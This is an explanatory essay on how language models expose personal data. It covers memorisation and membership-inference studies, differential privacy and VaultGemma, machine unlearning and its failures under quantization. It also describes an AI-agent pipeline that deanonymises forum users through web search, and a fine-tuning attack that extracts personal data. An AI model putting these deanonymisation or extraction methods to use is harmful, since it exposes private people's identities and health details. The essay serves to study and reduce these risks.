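A model can reveal a person's birthplace without reproducing any sentence from its training data. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, developed a dataset and test called WikiMem to detect when a model links a person to such a fact. The test covered 200 people with entries in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and 15 models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. Half of the people had a large web presence and half a small one, judged by the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles.

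For each person, Staufer tested occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. The test puts the true answer and 100 false ones in turn into the same sentence, such as "Maria was born in Graz", and compares the model's error on each version. It repeats this with 11 phrasings because a model may produce a fact in response to one wording but not another.

The lowest error alone would not show a link to Maria, since a model may find it likely that anyone was born in a big city. The test therefore measures how much the error falls when her name replaces a generic subject such as "this person". It then subtracts the average fall for similar-looking names, in case the model is only guessing from the sound or origin of her name:

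score = fall in error with Maria's name − average fall with similar names

Suppose the error for Graz is 30 with "this person" and 26 with Maria's name. Her name lowers the error by 4, while similar names lower it by 1 on average, so Graz scores 3. If Graz is her true birthplace and every false city scores lower, the model gets the answer right for that phrasing.

Staufer's main results use a strict standard that rewards consistently correct answers across phrasings. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. Every model did substantially better on the well-known group. If one successful phrasing is enough, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people rises above 80%. Someone trying to find out about Maria could try several phrasings, but would not know which answer was right.

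The rate did not always rise with model size. Among the less well-known people, it rose from 4.4% in the smallest Pythia model to 11.7% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, then fell to 9.5% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7%, below the 8-billion-parameter version. But when a larger model ranked the true answer first, it usually did so by a wider margin.

These results probably overstate how much models have learned about someone like Maria. Even the less well-known people have Wikidata entries, and other websites may repeat the same facts in many forms. None of the five properties was a diagnosis. The correction for similar names can't rule out every inference from other clues, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from a record about that person. A correct answer can still be damaging to the person, wherever it came from.

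### Detecting that a record was in the corpus

In the simple membership test from the Hubble experiments, low error on a text counted as a sign that the model had trained on it. In stronger tests, the tester trains many reference models, some with Maria's post and some without, and records each group's error on the post. If the target model's error is more like that of the models trained with the post, the tester concludes that the target model was trained on it too.

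In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to measure how well membership inference works. Each main test used 128 reference models. When the models were trained on a single pass through a corpus of typical size, the test never reached 0.70 on the scale used for Hubble, where guessing gives 0.50. On the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, it scored only 0.553.

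Repeated passes through the corpus made detection easier. For a model with 140 million parameters, the score rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The result for a single record was often unstable and could change with the order in which the training program processed the data. Few people could afford to train 128 reference models to check whether one forum post was in the training data, and cheaper tests generally do worse.

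Even the test's highest-scoring results would be weak evidence that Maria's post was in the corpus. Of the 1,000 records it rated most likely to be in the corpus, 713 were. But half of all the records in this experiment were in the corpus, so the odds were 1 to 1 before the test. Among the top 1,000 they rose to 713 to 287, or about 2.5 to 1. An investigator who initially put the chance that Maria's post was in the corpus at 1% would, with evidence of the same strength, raise it only to about 2.4%.

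Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 records and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. None of the records was realistically extractable. The easiest would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive membership test is therefore poor evidence that a model will reproduce a person's text, and text that resists extraction may still be detectable as training data.

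Learning that a person's record was in a model's training corpus can itself reveal sensitive information, depending on what everyone in the corpus has in common. Suppose a cancer clinic trains a model only on its own patients' records, and an insurer has Maria's routine blood results from another doctor, which don't mention cancer. If a membership test shows that the clinic's corpus contained those results, the insurer learns that Maria was a patient there, even though the model never outputs anything about her. For a model trained on much of the public web, the same finding would reveal only that the results were online somewhere.

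### Medical text and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often takes a model through a small, sensitive corpus several times. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned small, older models on 10,000 medical sentences in each of four languages. They then gave the text-generating models the first few words of a sentence and counted the distinct spans of training text the models reproduced. Five-word prompts produced fewer than 1,000 spans in English, about 1,200 in French, more than 6,000 in Spanish and more than 8,000 in Italian. With longer prompts, the Italian count passed 13,000.

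These counts suggest that a small corpus can be much more exposed than the average web page. They don't show how many patients a hospital's model would expose, because the sentences came from a general collection of medical text. The team also didn't compare the spans with text outside the models' training data, so some may have been stock medical phrases. The differences between languages are hard to interpret too, because each language had its own starting model.

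Mishra and colleagues ran membership tests on separate models that sorted the sentences by length. Accuracy ranged from 0.50 in French, no better than guessing, to 0.59 in English. In a test of counterfactual memorisation, most sentences scored close to zero, but 5–8% of those in English and Italian showed a measurable effect. So the average patient in a medical corpus may face little risk while a minority faces much more.

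The method of fine-tuning also affects the risk. Xiong and colleagues report that, in one comparison, retraining only a model's final part carried the highest risk of memorisation, while adding small trainable modules and leaving the rest unchanged carried less. They also describe an attack in which targeted fine-tuning makes a model more likely to reveal personal data from its original training. If the forum's owner publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can try this attack, and the owner can't stop them by limiting the number of questions or filtering the answers.

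### One post or many copies

If Maria's post appears once in a web-sized corpus and the model is trained on that corpus in a single pass, a stranger will probably not be able to extract it. Someone who knows her opening words might try thousands of times and fail. Even using a lot of computation, a test of whether the post was in the training data might do little better than guessing. This applies to typical posts, and hers may be one of the unusual ones that models memorise more easily.

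If hundreds of pages have copied a post, the model is more likely to reproduce it word for word, and to do so for people who were not looking for it. If the copies also include Maria's name, someone who knows only the name may be able to get the diagnosis.

The forum's owner can also create repetition. If it fine-tunes a model in ten passes over the archive, the model processes Maria's post ten times, although she published it once.

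## Separating the effect of one person's record from what the model learns anyway

A model may reveal Maria's diagnosis even if it was never trained on her 2014 post. Thousands of other patients have written about lupus, and a model can learn from their posts which symptoms tend to occur together. If Maria mentions joint pain and a rash across her cheeks on another site, the model may suggest lupus.

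### The smoker and the insurer

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) illustrates this distinction with a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer learns of the finding and raises a smoker's premiums, so she is worse off. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without her data, and her premiums would have risen just as much. The finding may also help her if it persuades her to quit.

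Dwork and Roth (2014) conclude in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that such a study has not leaked the smoker's information. An insurer that already knew she smoked can now tell more about her health, but she would be in the same position if she had stayed out of the study.

The same reasoning applies to training. If a model harms Maria only through what it learned from other patients, she would have suffered that harm even if the forum's owner had kept her post in the database but left it out of the training data. Training on her record therefore did not cause the harm, although building the model may have.

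By this way of counting, researchers could truthfully tell each of 10,000 patients that her own record made almost no difference, even though there would be no study without those 10,000 records. Whether a negligible contribution can matter morally is a separate question from whether it leaves the contributor worse off.

### A limit on one record's effect

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the outcome of training. A training procedure satisfies it if the following holds for every pair of corpora that differ in one record, and for every set of outcomes:

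Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

- M is the training procedure, including its random choices.
- D is a corpus that contains Maria's record, and D′ is the same corpus without it. The inequality must also hold with the two swapped.
- S is any set of possible outcomes, such as all the models that complete "Maria has" with "lupus".
- Pr is the probability that the outcome falls in S, given the random choices M makes.
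- e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) controls how far the two probabilities may differ. If ε and δ are both 0, the probabilities must be equal, so the record has no effect at all.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that the limit set by ε fails.

Suppose Maria would have a 1% chance of some bad outcome, such as losing a job offer, if the owner trained the model without her post. Ignoring δ, with an ε of 0.1, including the post can raise this chance to at most 1% × e^0.1, or about 1.1%. With an ε of 2, the limit is 1% × e^2, or about 7.4%.

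| ε | e^ε | A 1% chance rises to at most | A 50% chance rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 93.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

The figures for a 50% chance, and both figures for an ε of 8, come from applying the inequality to the chance that the bad outcome does *not* happen, since the inequality also limits how far that chance can fall. At an ε of 8, the formal guarantee gives Maria almost no protection. But these figures are upper limits, and the real effect of a record is often much smaller. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, since the mathematics can't determine how much extra risk is acceptable.

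Differential privacy's guarantee covers a job offer as well as the model's output, because nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken it unless they go back to the data. It also holds no matter what else an employer knows about Maria. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project, in *Differential Privacy*, stresses that it applies however eccentric a person's details are. That matters for people with unusual histories, whose records models are most likely to memorise. Counterfactual memorisation also compares results with and without a person's record, but it measures the average difference after training, whereas differential privacy limits the worst-case difference in advance.

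The limit weakens as the owner reuses the data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the simplest rule, which is to add the values of ε. If the owner trains a new model on the archive every year for three years, with an ε of 2 each time, the total is 6, and the factor e^ε grows from about 7 to about 403. More careful accounting can give a lower total, but each new model still adds to Maria's risk.

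### How private training works

Ordinary training lets an unusual post push the weights much harder than a typical one. The standard private method changes each training step to prevent this:

1. The program picks a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. It calculates the slopes for each record separately, instead of averaging them straight away.
3. It clips each record's contribution. If the slopes, taken together as an arrow, are longer than a fixed limit, the program shrinks the arrow to that limit and keeps its direction.
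4. It adds up the clipped contributions and adds random noise to the total.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights.

In a model with two weights and a length limit of 1, Maria's post might have slopes of 3 and 4. These make an arrow of length 5, so the program shrinks them to 0.6 and 0.8. Another patient's post has slopes of 0.3 and 0.4, which make an arrow of length 0.5, so the program leaves them unchanged. The two contributions add up to 0.9 and 1.2. If the noise is 0.5 and −0.7, the noisy total is 1.4 and 0.5.

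Without Maria's post, the total before noise would have been 0.3 and 0.4. Noise of 1.1 and 0.1 would then have produced the same 1.4 and 0.5. Someone who sees only the noisy total can't be sure whether it included Maria's post. Clipping is necessary because noise of this size could not hide the original slopes of 3 and 4. Random selection also helps, because an observer doesn't know whether Maria's post was chosen for the batch.

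The noise also obscures the patterns the program is meant to learn. The program can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of posts, because many small contributions in the same direction add up to far more than the noise, but it can't learn one that appears in a single post. Private training therefore works best with very large batches, which make the noise small relative to the total.

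### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10, or about one in nine billion. The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, compared with 1,024 longer sequences in the Hubble experiments. The corpus held 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of selection at each of the 100,000 training steps.

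The team tested for memorisation by running the standard verbatim extraction test on about a million samples from the training data. They found no exact matches and no near matches, defined as text differing by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested, all trained without differential privacy, had reproduced some text. This kind of test can miss text that a different prompt would extract, as the attack on ChatGPT showed, so the formal guarantee is the stronger evidence.

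This lowered VaultGemma's quality. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and a version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
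| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, put the loss at about five years of progress. Part of VaultGemma's gap with Gemma 3 may come from its use of Gemma 2's older design and training recipe rather than from its privacy protection.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined one drawback of differential privacy in more detail. They asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the percentage of claims that the original Wikipedia articles supported. On science topics, the average was 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.5% for VaultGemma, which had probably trained on the articles. GPT-2 did about as well as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though its training ended before the articles existed.

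The researchers also trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to test how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it under private training. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts even at that rate. These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, whose far larger batches let it learn some facts with an ε of 2, but the method does predict that stronger privacy requires more repetition.

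Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model tends to produce false information in place of facts it failed to learn. A model that learned nothing from Maria's post might therefore still link her name to an illness, and an employer who believed this could harm her as much as one who had learned the truth.

Private training can separate what Maria contributed about a common illness from what other patients contributed. But if she is the only person in the corpus who describes an illness, there is nothing to separate, because everything the model learns about it comes from her.

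VaultGemma was the largest openly released model trained privately from scratch when it appeared in September 2025, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of such a model a year later. Google has since also worked on a cheaper option, which is to fine-tune a finished model privately. Sinha presented tools for this in the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code.

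The forum's owner could do the same with its archive. Private fine-tuning would limit what the model learns from Maria's post during that step, but it would not protect the text used to train the original model. If that model's developer had already scraped the forum, the original model might have memorised her post, and private fine-tuning would not erase it. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that describing such a fine-tuned model as private can create a false sense of security.

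### When other people write about Maria

Differential privacy protects whatever its designers define as one record. VaultGemma's record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the guarantee treats each repeat of a sequence as a separate record. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times. For a group of k records, the limit weakens from ε to k × ε. Seven copies of Maria's post would give 7 × 2 = 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection for all seven together.

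According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma can generally supply a fact if many sequences contain information about it, but essentially cannot if the fact occurs in only one. They add that where the data clearly maps to users, protecting each user would be better than protecting each sequence. A forum has usernames, so its owner could treat everything Maria wrote as one record and limit its combined effect.

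That would still leave out what other people write about her. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie in a conversation that doesn't include Alice. Deleting every message Alice wrote leaves both of Bob's messages. Deleting their whole conversation still leaves Bob's message to Charlie.

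On the forum, Maria's sister might ask for advice about "my sister's lupus", and ten members might wish Maria well by name. A model could learn the diagnosis from their posts even if the owner had limited the effect of everything Maria wrote. The GDPR's definition of personal data fits this case better than treating each user's posts as one record, because it covers any information relating to Maria, whoever wrote it. But a training program can't easily group text by the person it relates to, because it would have to identify "my sister" as Maria and a remark about avoiding the sun as a possible reference to her illness.

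Information can remain private even when many people repeat it. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked documents about offshore companies that more than 300 journalists discussed for over a year before publishing anything. A model trained on the journalists' emails could have learned the subject of the investigation from hundreds of differently worded messages, and removing duplicates might not have prevented this. Support groups and companies also share secrets among many people, so no set number of repetitions can determine whether information is still secret.

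Brown and colleagues would prefer a guarantee for each secret rather than each record or user, but that would require knowing where every secret begins and ends. Differential privacy is attractive partly because it doesn't require this knowledge. They accept that private training is better for Maria than ordinary training on the same text, but they object to treating protection of a unit of data as protection of her privacy. They recommend training only on text that people intended for public use.

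The phrase "without Maria's record" can mean several things. Leaving out one copy of her post may change nothing. To show what training on her personal data did to her, the comparison has to leave out every text about her, including her sister's. This is the comparison that current methods are least able to guarantee.

### Inferring facts from text outside the corpus

Language models can also expose people through what they infer from text given to them after training. Suppose the forum's owner never trains a model on Maria's posts, but a stranger copies them into a chatbot and asks who wrote them. One post mentions a tram line, another a school reunion, and a third marking homework during the holidays. The model may infer her city, rough age and occupation. If it can search the web, it may also find her name on a school's staff page. The stranger can then link her name to the diagnosis in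 the posts.

Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from people's writing with high accuracy. AutoProfiler, a system that Du and colleagues described in 2025, divides the work among four specialised AI agents and extracts personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy. But its developers still relied on manual LinkedIn searches to connect those attributes with real identities.

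In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated that step as well. They tested their method on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1–4.

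The team also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Based on the researchers' own checks, the agent appeared to correctly identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It gave two more names that seemed wrong.

To test larger groups, Lermen and colleagues built a system in which a language model first extracts clues from each account's posts. The system then converts the clues into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and searches for the most similar accounts. Language models compare the best candidates in detail and choose one. Finally, the system estimates its confidence in that choice and makes no guess if confidence is too low. The table shows how many people it matched correctly when the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of its guesses were right.

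| Task | Candidates | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Match one user's posts from different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Match one user's older and newer Reddit posts | 10,000 | About a third |

An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employers and cities, matched 0.1% of the LinkedIn users at the same standard. The figure for film forums is low partly because many of those users had revealed little. About half had mentioned only one film on both sides. With a looser threshold, where 90% of guesses were right, the system matched 3.1% of people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Maria's risk therefore depends heavily on how much she has written.

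These results probably overstate the danger to people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who links a discussion account to a LinkedIn profile isn't hiding, and may reveal more in other posts. The film and Reddit tests avoid this problem by splitting one account in two, but a person who keeps separate accounts may write differently in each.

Some of the success might also come from memorisation, because the models had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain all of it, since performance improved with more reasoning. In the LinkedIn test, more reasoning raised the share of correct matches from 36.0% to 45.1% at the strictest threshold, but made no clear difference when the researchers allowed more errors. In the film test, it helped at both thresholds. Memorisation is less likely to explain the interview results, because Anthropic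 had released the interviews only about two months before the study appeared, and the models had probably not trained on them.

### Whose data makes inference possible

Inference resembles the smoker's case. The insurer combined a general finding with what it already knew about the smoker, just as the stranger combines a model's general knowledge with Maria's posts. Differential privacy prevents neither, because it limits what one record adds to the model but leaves the general knowledge in place. Even a perfectly private model could identify Maria if it were good enough at interpreting clues.

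The stranger could still have identified Maria if the owner had left her posts out of the corpus, so training on her data did not cause the harm.

It is less clear whether the harm depends on training on personal data at all. A model could learn which city has a particular tram line from timetables and encyclopedias, but its skill at guessing someone's age or occupation may come from millions of personal posts. None of these experiments compared models trained with and without such posts, so they don't show how much the skill depends on them. If it depends on them heavily, training on personal data contributes to the harm, but hardly anyone could show that her own post did, so a complaint would have to concern the practice as a whole.

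The link to building and using the model is more direct. The company chose to offer a tool that can do this, and the stranger chose to use it on Maria. Lermen and colleagues point out that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also notice. But work that once took hours now costs a few dollars, so a stranger can do to thousands of people what once made sense only for a few.

The remedies Lermen and colleagues discuss also concern access and use rather than training. Websites can limit how quickly outsiders download posts, detect scraping and restrict bulk exports. AI companies can look for customers who are trying to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this will work well because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. For Maria, the forum's decision to leave twelve years of her posts open to anyone may matter more here than its decision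 to train on them.

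## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Erasing Maria's post from the database and the backups doesn't change the model's weights, and the owner can't just subtract her post's contribution from them. In the toy model with one weight, training on "lupus" moved the weight from −2 to −1.9119, a change of 0.0881. Suppose the next step trained on the other patient's "asthma" and moved it to −1.9248. Subtracting 0.0881 gives −2.0129, but a model trained only on the second post would be at −2.0119. The results differ because the size of the second step depended on the weight's value after training on Maria's post. The difference is tiny here, but a real run may take tens of thousands of steps after hers, and each one depends on all the steps before it.

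Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without those records. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights and aims for a similar result with much less computation.

Training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines "the same result" in terms of probabilities. Unlearning succeeds if it produces every possible model with exactly the same probability as training without the record would. This standard requires that the record have no influence, whereas differential privacy only limits its influence. Because the standard concerns probabilities, Maria can't check the owner's work by looking at the new weights. She has to trust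 the procedure that produced them or get someone to audit it.

### Retraining only part of a model

Retraining from scratch without Maria's post is the simplest exact method. It is usually too expensive to repeat for every request, and deadlines are short. California's privacy law, for example, gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, which they can extend to 90. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper exact method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

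1. The owner divides the corpus into shards and puts each record in only one of them.
2. The training program trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. Within each shard, the program adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, the system combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
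5. When someone asks for deletion, the program retrains only the model for that person's shard, starting from the copy it saved before reaching their slice.

Suppose the forum has a million posts, split into 20 shards of 50,000, and each shard is split into four slices of 12,500. To train one shard's model, the program goes through 12,500 posts in the first stage, then 25,000, 37,500 and 50,000 as it adds slices, for a total of 125,000. If Maria's post is in the third slice, removing it means repeating the last two stages, or 87,500 posts. That is 70% of the work of training that shard's model and 3.5% of the work of training all 20.

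The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If K people ask at once and each is equally likely to be in any of S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is:

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards, this is 5% for one request, 64% for 20 requests and 95% for 60.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records, and 18 requests 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both tests. ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object, was much harder. SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19.45 points.

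The loss happens because each model learns from a twentieth of the data and may have very few examples of each kind of object. People with rare conditions would probably fare worst. Only one of the forum's 20 models would have trained on Maria's post, and the other 19 could outvote it when the next patient with her illness asked a question.

Accuracy fell considerably less when training started from a model already trained on public data. In one test with ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But SISA would then cover only the additional training, and private fine-tuning has the same limit.

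The owner also has to set up the shards before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this rules out using the method on an existing model like Llama 3 405B, and that the method remains very expensive for large generative models.

### Replaying the training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) proposes another exact method, which keeps a single model but requires a detailed log. For each small batch, the training program logs which records it contained and their order, the number that fixed its random choices, the learning rate, and whether the batch completed a training step. The program also saves occasional copies of the weights and of the running averages that help set the size of each step.

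When Maria asks for deletion, the owner removes her post from the stored data and loads the last copy of the model saved before the program first reached the post. The program then repeats the rest of the training run from the log. Wherever her post appeared, the program inserts dummy text that contributes nothing to the error.

In the largest test, X trained an existing Pythia model further on 20,256 records and then deleted 1,013 of them at random. All 2.8 billion weights of the replayed model matched those from a separate run that excluded the deleted records. But the replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183 seconds.

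The replay was slow because it had to start before the earliest deleted record. If m deleted records are scattered at random through a run, replay repeats about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even if a copy of the model was saved just before the earliest one. That is half the run for one record and about 95% for 20. Replay is fast only when all the deleted records came late in training.

It also works only if the owner kept the log from the start and can reproduce the original hardware and software conditions. X tested it on single processors, but developers train large models on thousands. The log keeps an identifier for each deleted record, which could itself be personal data if it is a username.

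"Exact" here means that the replay reproduces the original run with blanks where the deleted records were. When X instead packed the remaining records into full batches, the resulting weights were different. Both procedures train without the deleted records, and X doesn't argue that either gives the only correct version of "a model trained without them".

Exact deletion may also have little observable effect. In another test, X removed 400 question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors, and the model's scores on those questions barely changed. The reason is unclear from this test because X did not measure how much the model knew about the authors before training on them.

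### Pushing the weights the other way

Most unlearning methods for language models are approximate, and many build on gradient ascent. Gradient ascent reverses the sign in the ordinary training rule, which raises the error on a text instead of lowering it, as Mandal and Gottwald (2025) set out in *UNO*:

new w = w + η × (∂L/∂w)

In the toy model, one such step on "lupus" moves the weight from −1.912 to −1.999 and lowers the word's probability from 0.129 to 0.119, about where it was before training. The rule has no stopping point because the error, −log p, has no upper limit. Further steps keep lowering the probability and make the model worse at predicting Maria's words than if it had never trained on them.

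The same weights also help the model predict other people's text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite a benchmark in which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's performance on the data it was meant to keep. Developers therefore add ordinary training on that data. The program then minimises:

(error on the data to keep) − λ × (error on the data to forget)

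A larger λ puts more weight on forgetting. In the same benchmark, a combined method of this kind reduced the performance loss to 18%.

Negative preference optimisation reduces the damage in a different way, by weakening the push as forgetting proceeds. The name comes from a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the program has only the worse answer, which is the text to forget:

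1. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model.
2. It divides the probability that the current model gives Maria's text by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Call this ratio r.
3. It takes a gradient-ascent step, multiplied in a simple version of the method by 2r/(1 + r).
4. It repeats this, usually alongside training on the data to keep.

At the start, r is 1 and the step has its full strength. The strength falls to 0.2 when Maria's text has become nine times less likely, and to 0.02 when it has become 99 times less likely. The model therefore drifts less from its original behaviour.

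Both methods need the text they are meant to remove, so the owner has to keep Maria's post until the unlearning is finished. For models that analyse faces, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, tested a method that needs only one sample from the person being forgotten. Before any request arrives, the owner builds a separate memory with an entry for each person. To forget someone, the owner deletes their entry and readjusts the model using that one sample and everyone else's data. This was up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining. But the entries are derived from people's photographs, and Fan and colleagues don't claim that deleting one removes everything the model learned about the person.

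### How removed content comes back

Approximate unlearning can pass a test but fail when someone compresses the model. Companies often quantize a model to save memory, which means rounding its weights to a small number of permitted values. Suppose the permitted values are 0.05 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.405. Both numbers round to 0.40, so the compressed weight is the same as it would be without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that this is likely whenever the change is smaller than half the distance between permitted values.

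Zhang and colleagues tested how compression affects unlearning, using news articles and the *Harry Potter* books. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Compressing them to 4 bits per weight raised that to 83%.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) still found the problem in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, reporting a rise from about 13% to roughly 54% on the news articles. They reduced it by imitating the rounding during unlearning and changing only the layers most involved in the forgotten text. For one form of gradient ascent, this cut the compressed model's score on the forgotten knowledge from 50.1 to 28.3, but its score on knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.

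Developers make small changes when unlearning because large ones damage the model, but the rounding used in compression can erase small changes. A developer could test the compressed version before releasing it. But if the developer publishes the full weights, anyone who downloads them can compress them, and many people would do so just to run the model on a cheaper computer.

Brief retraining is another way to check what remains. A model that has lost some data should take as long to relearn it as a model that never had it would take to learn it. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, score this by taking the model's error on the forgotten data after each retraining step, subtracting the lowest error it could reach, and adding up the results. If the lowest error is 0.1, a model whose errors run 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 scores 0.8 + 0.2 + 0 =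 1.0, and one whose errors run 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 scores 1.7. Both start with the same error, but the first model's lower score suggests that it had kept more of the data it was supposed to forget.

Mandal and Gottwald ran a similar test on image generators that had unlearned whole categories of picture. A face generator regained the forgotten category faster than a model retrained without it, so the information was still in the weights. A generator of handwritten digits regained a forgotten digit more slowly than the retrained model. That is better for secrecy, but the model still did not behave as if it had never trained on the digit.

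Nearly all of this evidence concerns books, sets of articles or whole categories of image. Removing a single post may take a smaller change to the weights, which rounding could erase even more easily. But the post may also have left too little in the model for anyone to recover. Researchers have few reliable ways to test which is true of a given record.

### Similar records and traces of the removal

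Other people's text can keep Maria's information in a model even after perfect unlearning. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which each target record had many similar records. Using small image models, they removed one target picture from the training data, retrained from scratch and tried to reconstruct training pictures from the new weights. They could still recover something that closely resembled the target if similar pictures remained in the dataset, but not if there were none.

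The researchers also tested eight approximate unlearning methods on language models, using 50 paraphrases of each target question and answer. After unlearning the target, the models could generally still answer the paraphrased questions. They also tended to answer the target question better than models whose training data had contained no paraphrases. In one case, the model lost its basic ability to answer questions after unlearning.

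Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining a model without a record can fall short of true unlearning, because related records retain some of its influence. This goes beyond the usual definition, under which retraining without the record counts as success. Their results are better evidence that a single record is the wrong thing to remove. The model's owner would have to find every quotation of Maria's post, and her sister's messages too, before even exact unlearning could remove her diagnosis. Some of that text also belongs to people who may want to keep what they wrote.

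Unlearning can reveal what someone wanted to hide. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that sort images into ten classes, after one or three of those classes had been removed. The attacker has only the finished model and, for each class, adjusts random noise until the model is as confident as possible that it belongs to that class. If the model's confidence stays unusually low, the attacker concludes that the class was removed.

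With access to the weights, this attack correctly identified more than 80% of classes as removed or kept on all four datasets. Zheng and colleagues compare that with 50% for random guessing. But an attacker who always answered "kept" would be correct for nine classes in ten when only one has been removed, so the overall rate doesn't show how often the attack finds the removed class. Retraining from scratch was among the five methods they attacked, so exact unlearning doesn't prevent this kind of leak.

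A missing class is much easier to notice than one missing post, but Maria would face a greater risk if someone had both versions of the model. Zheng and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers compared a model's predictions before and after unlearning to infer whose data had been removed. Companies usually replace the old version, which makes this harder. But if the forum's owner published the model's weights in 2026 and an unlearned version in 2027, anyone could keep both and look for the posts on which they differ most.

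### Removing data, suppressing outputs and preventing harm

Even a perfect method for removing a person's data from a model would achieve only one of the things people want from unlearning. Bogen and colleagues distinguish three goals: removing the data's influence on the model, suppressing what the model outputs, and controlling what people do with the outputs. They argue that success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

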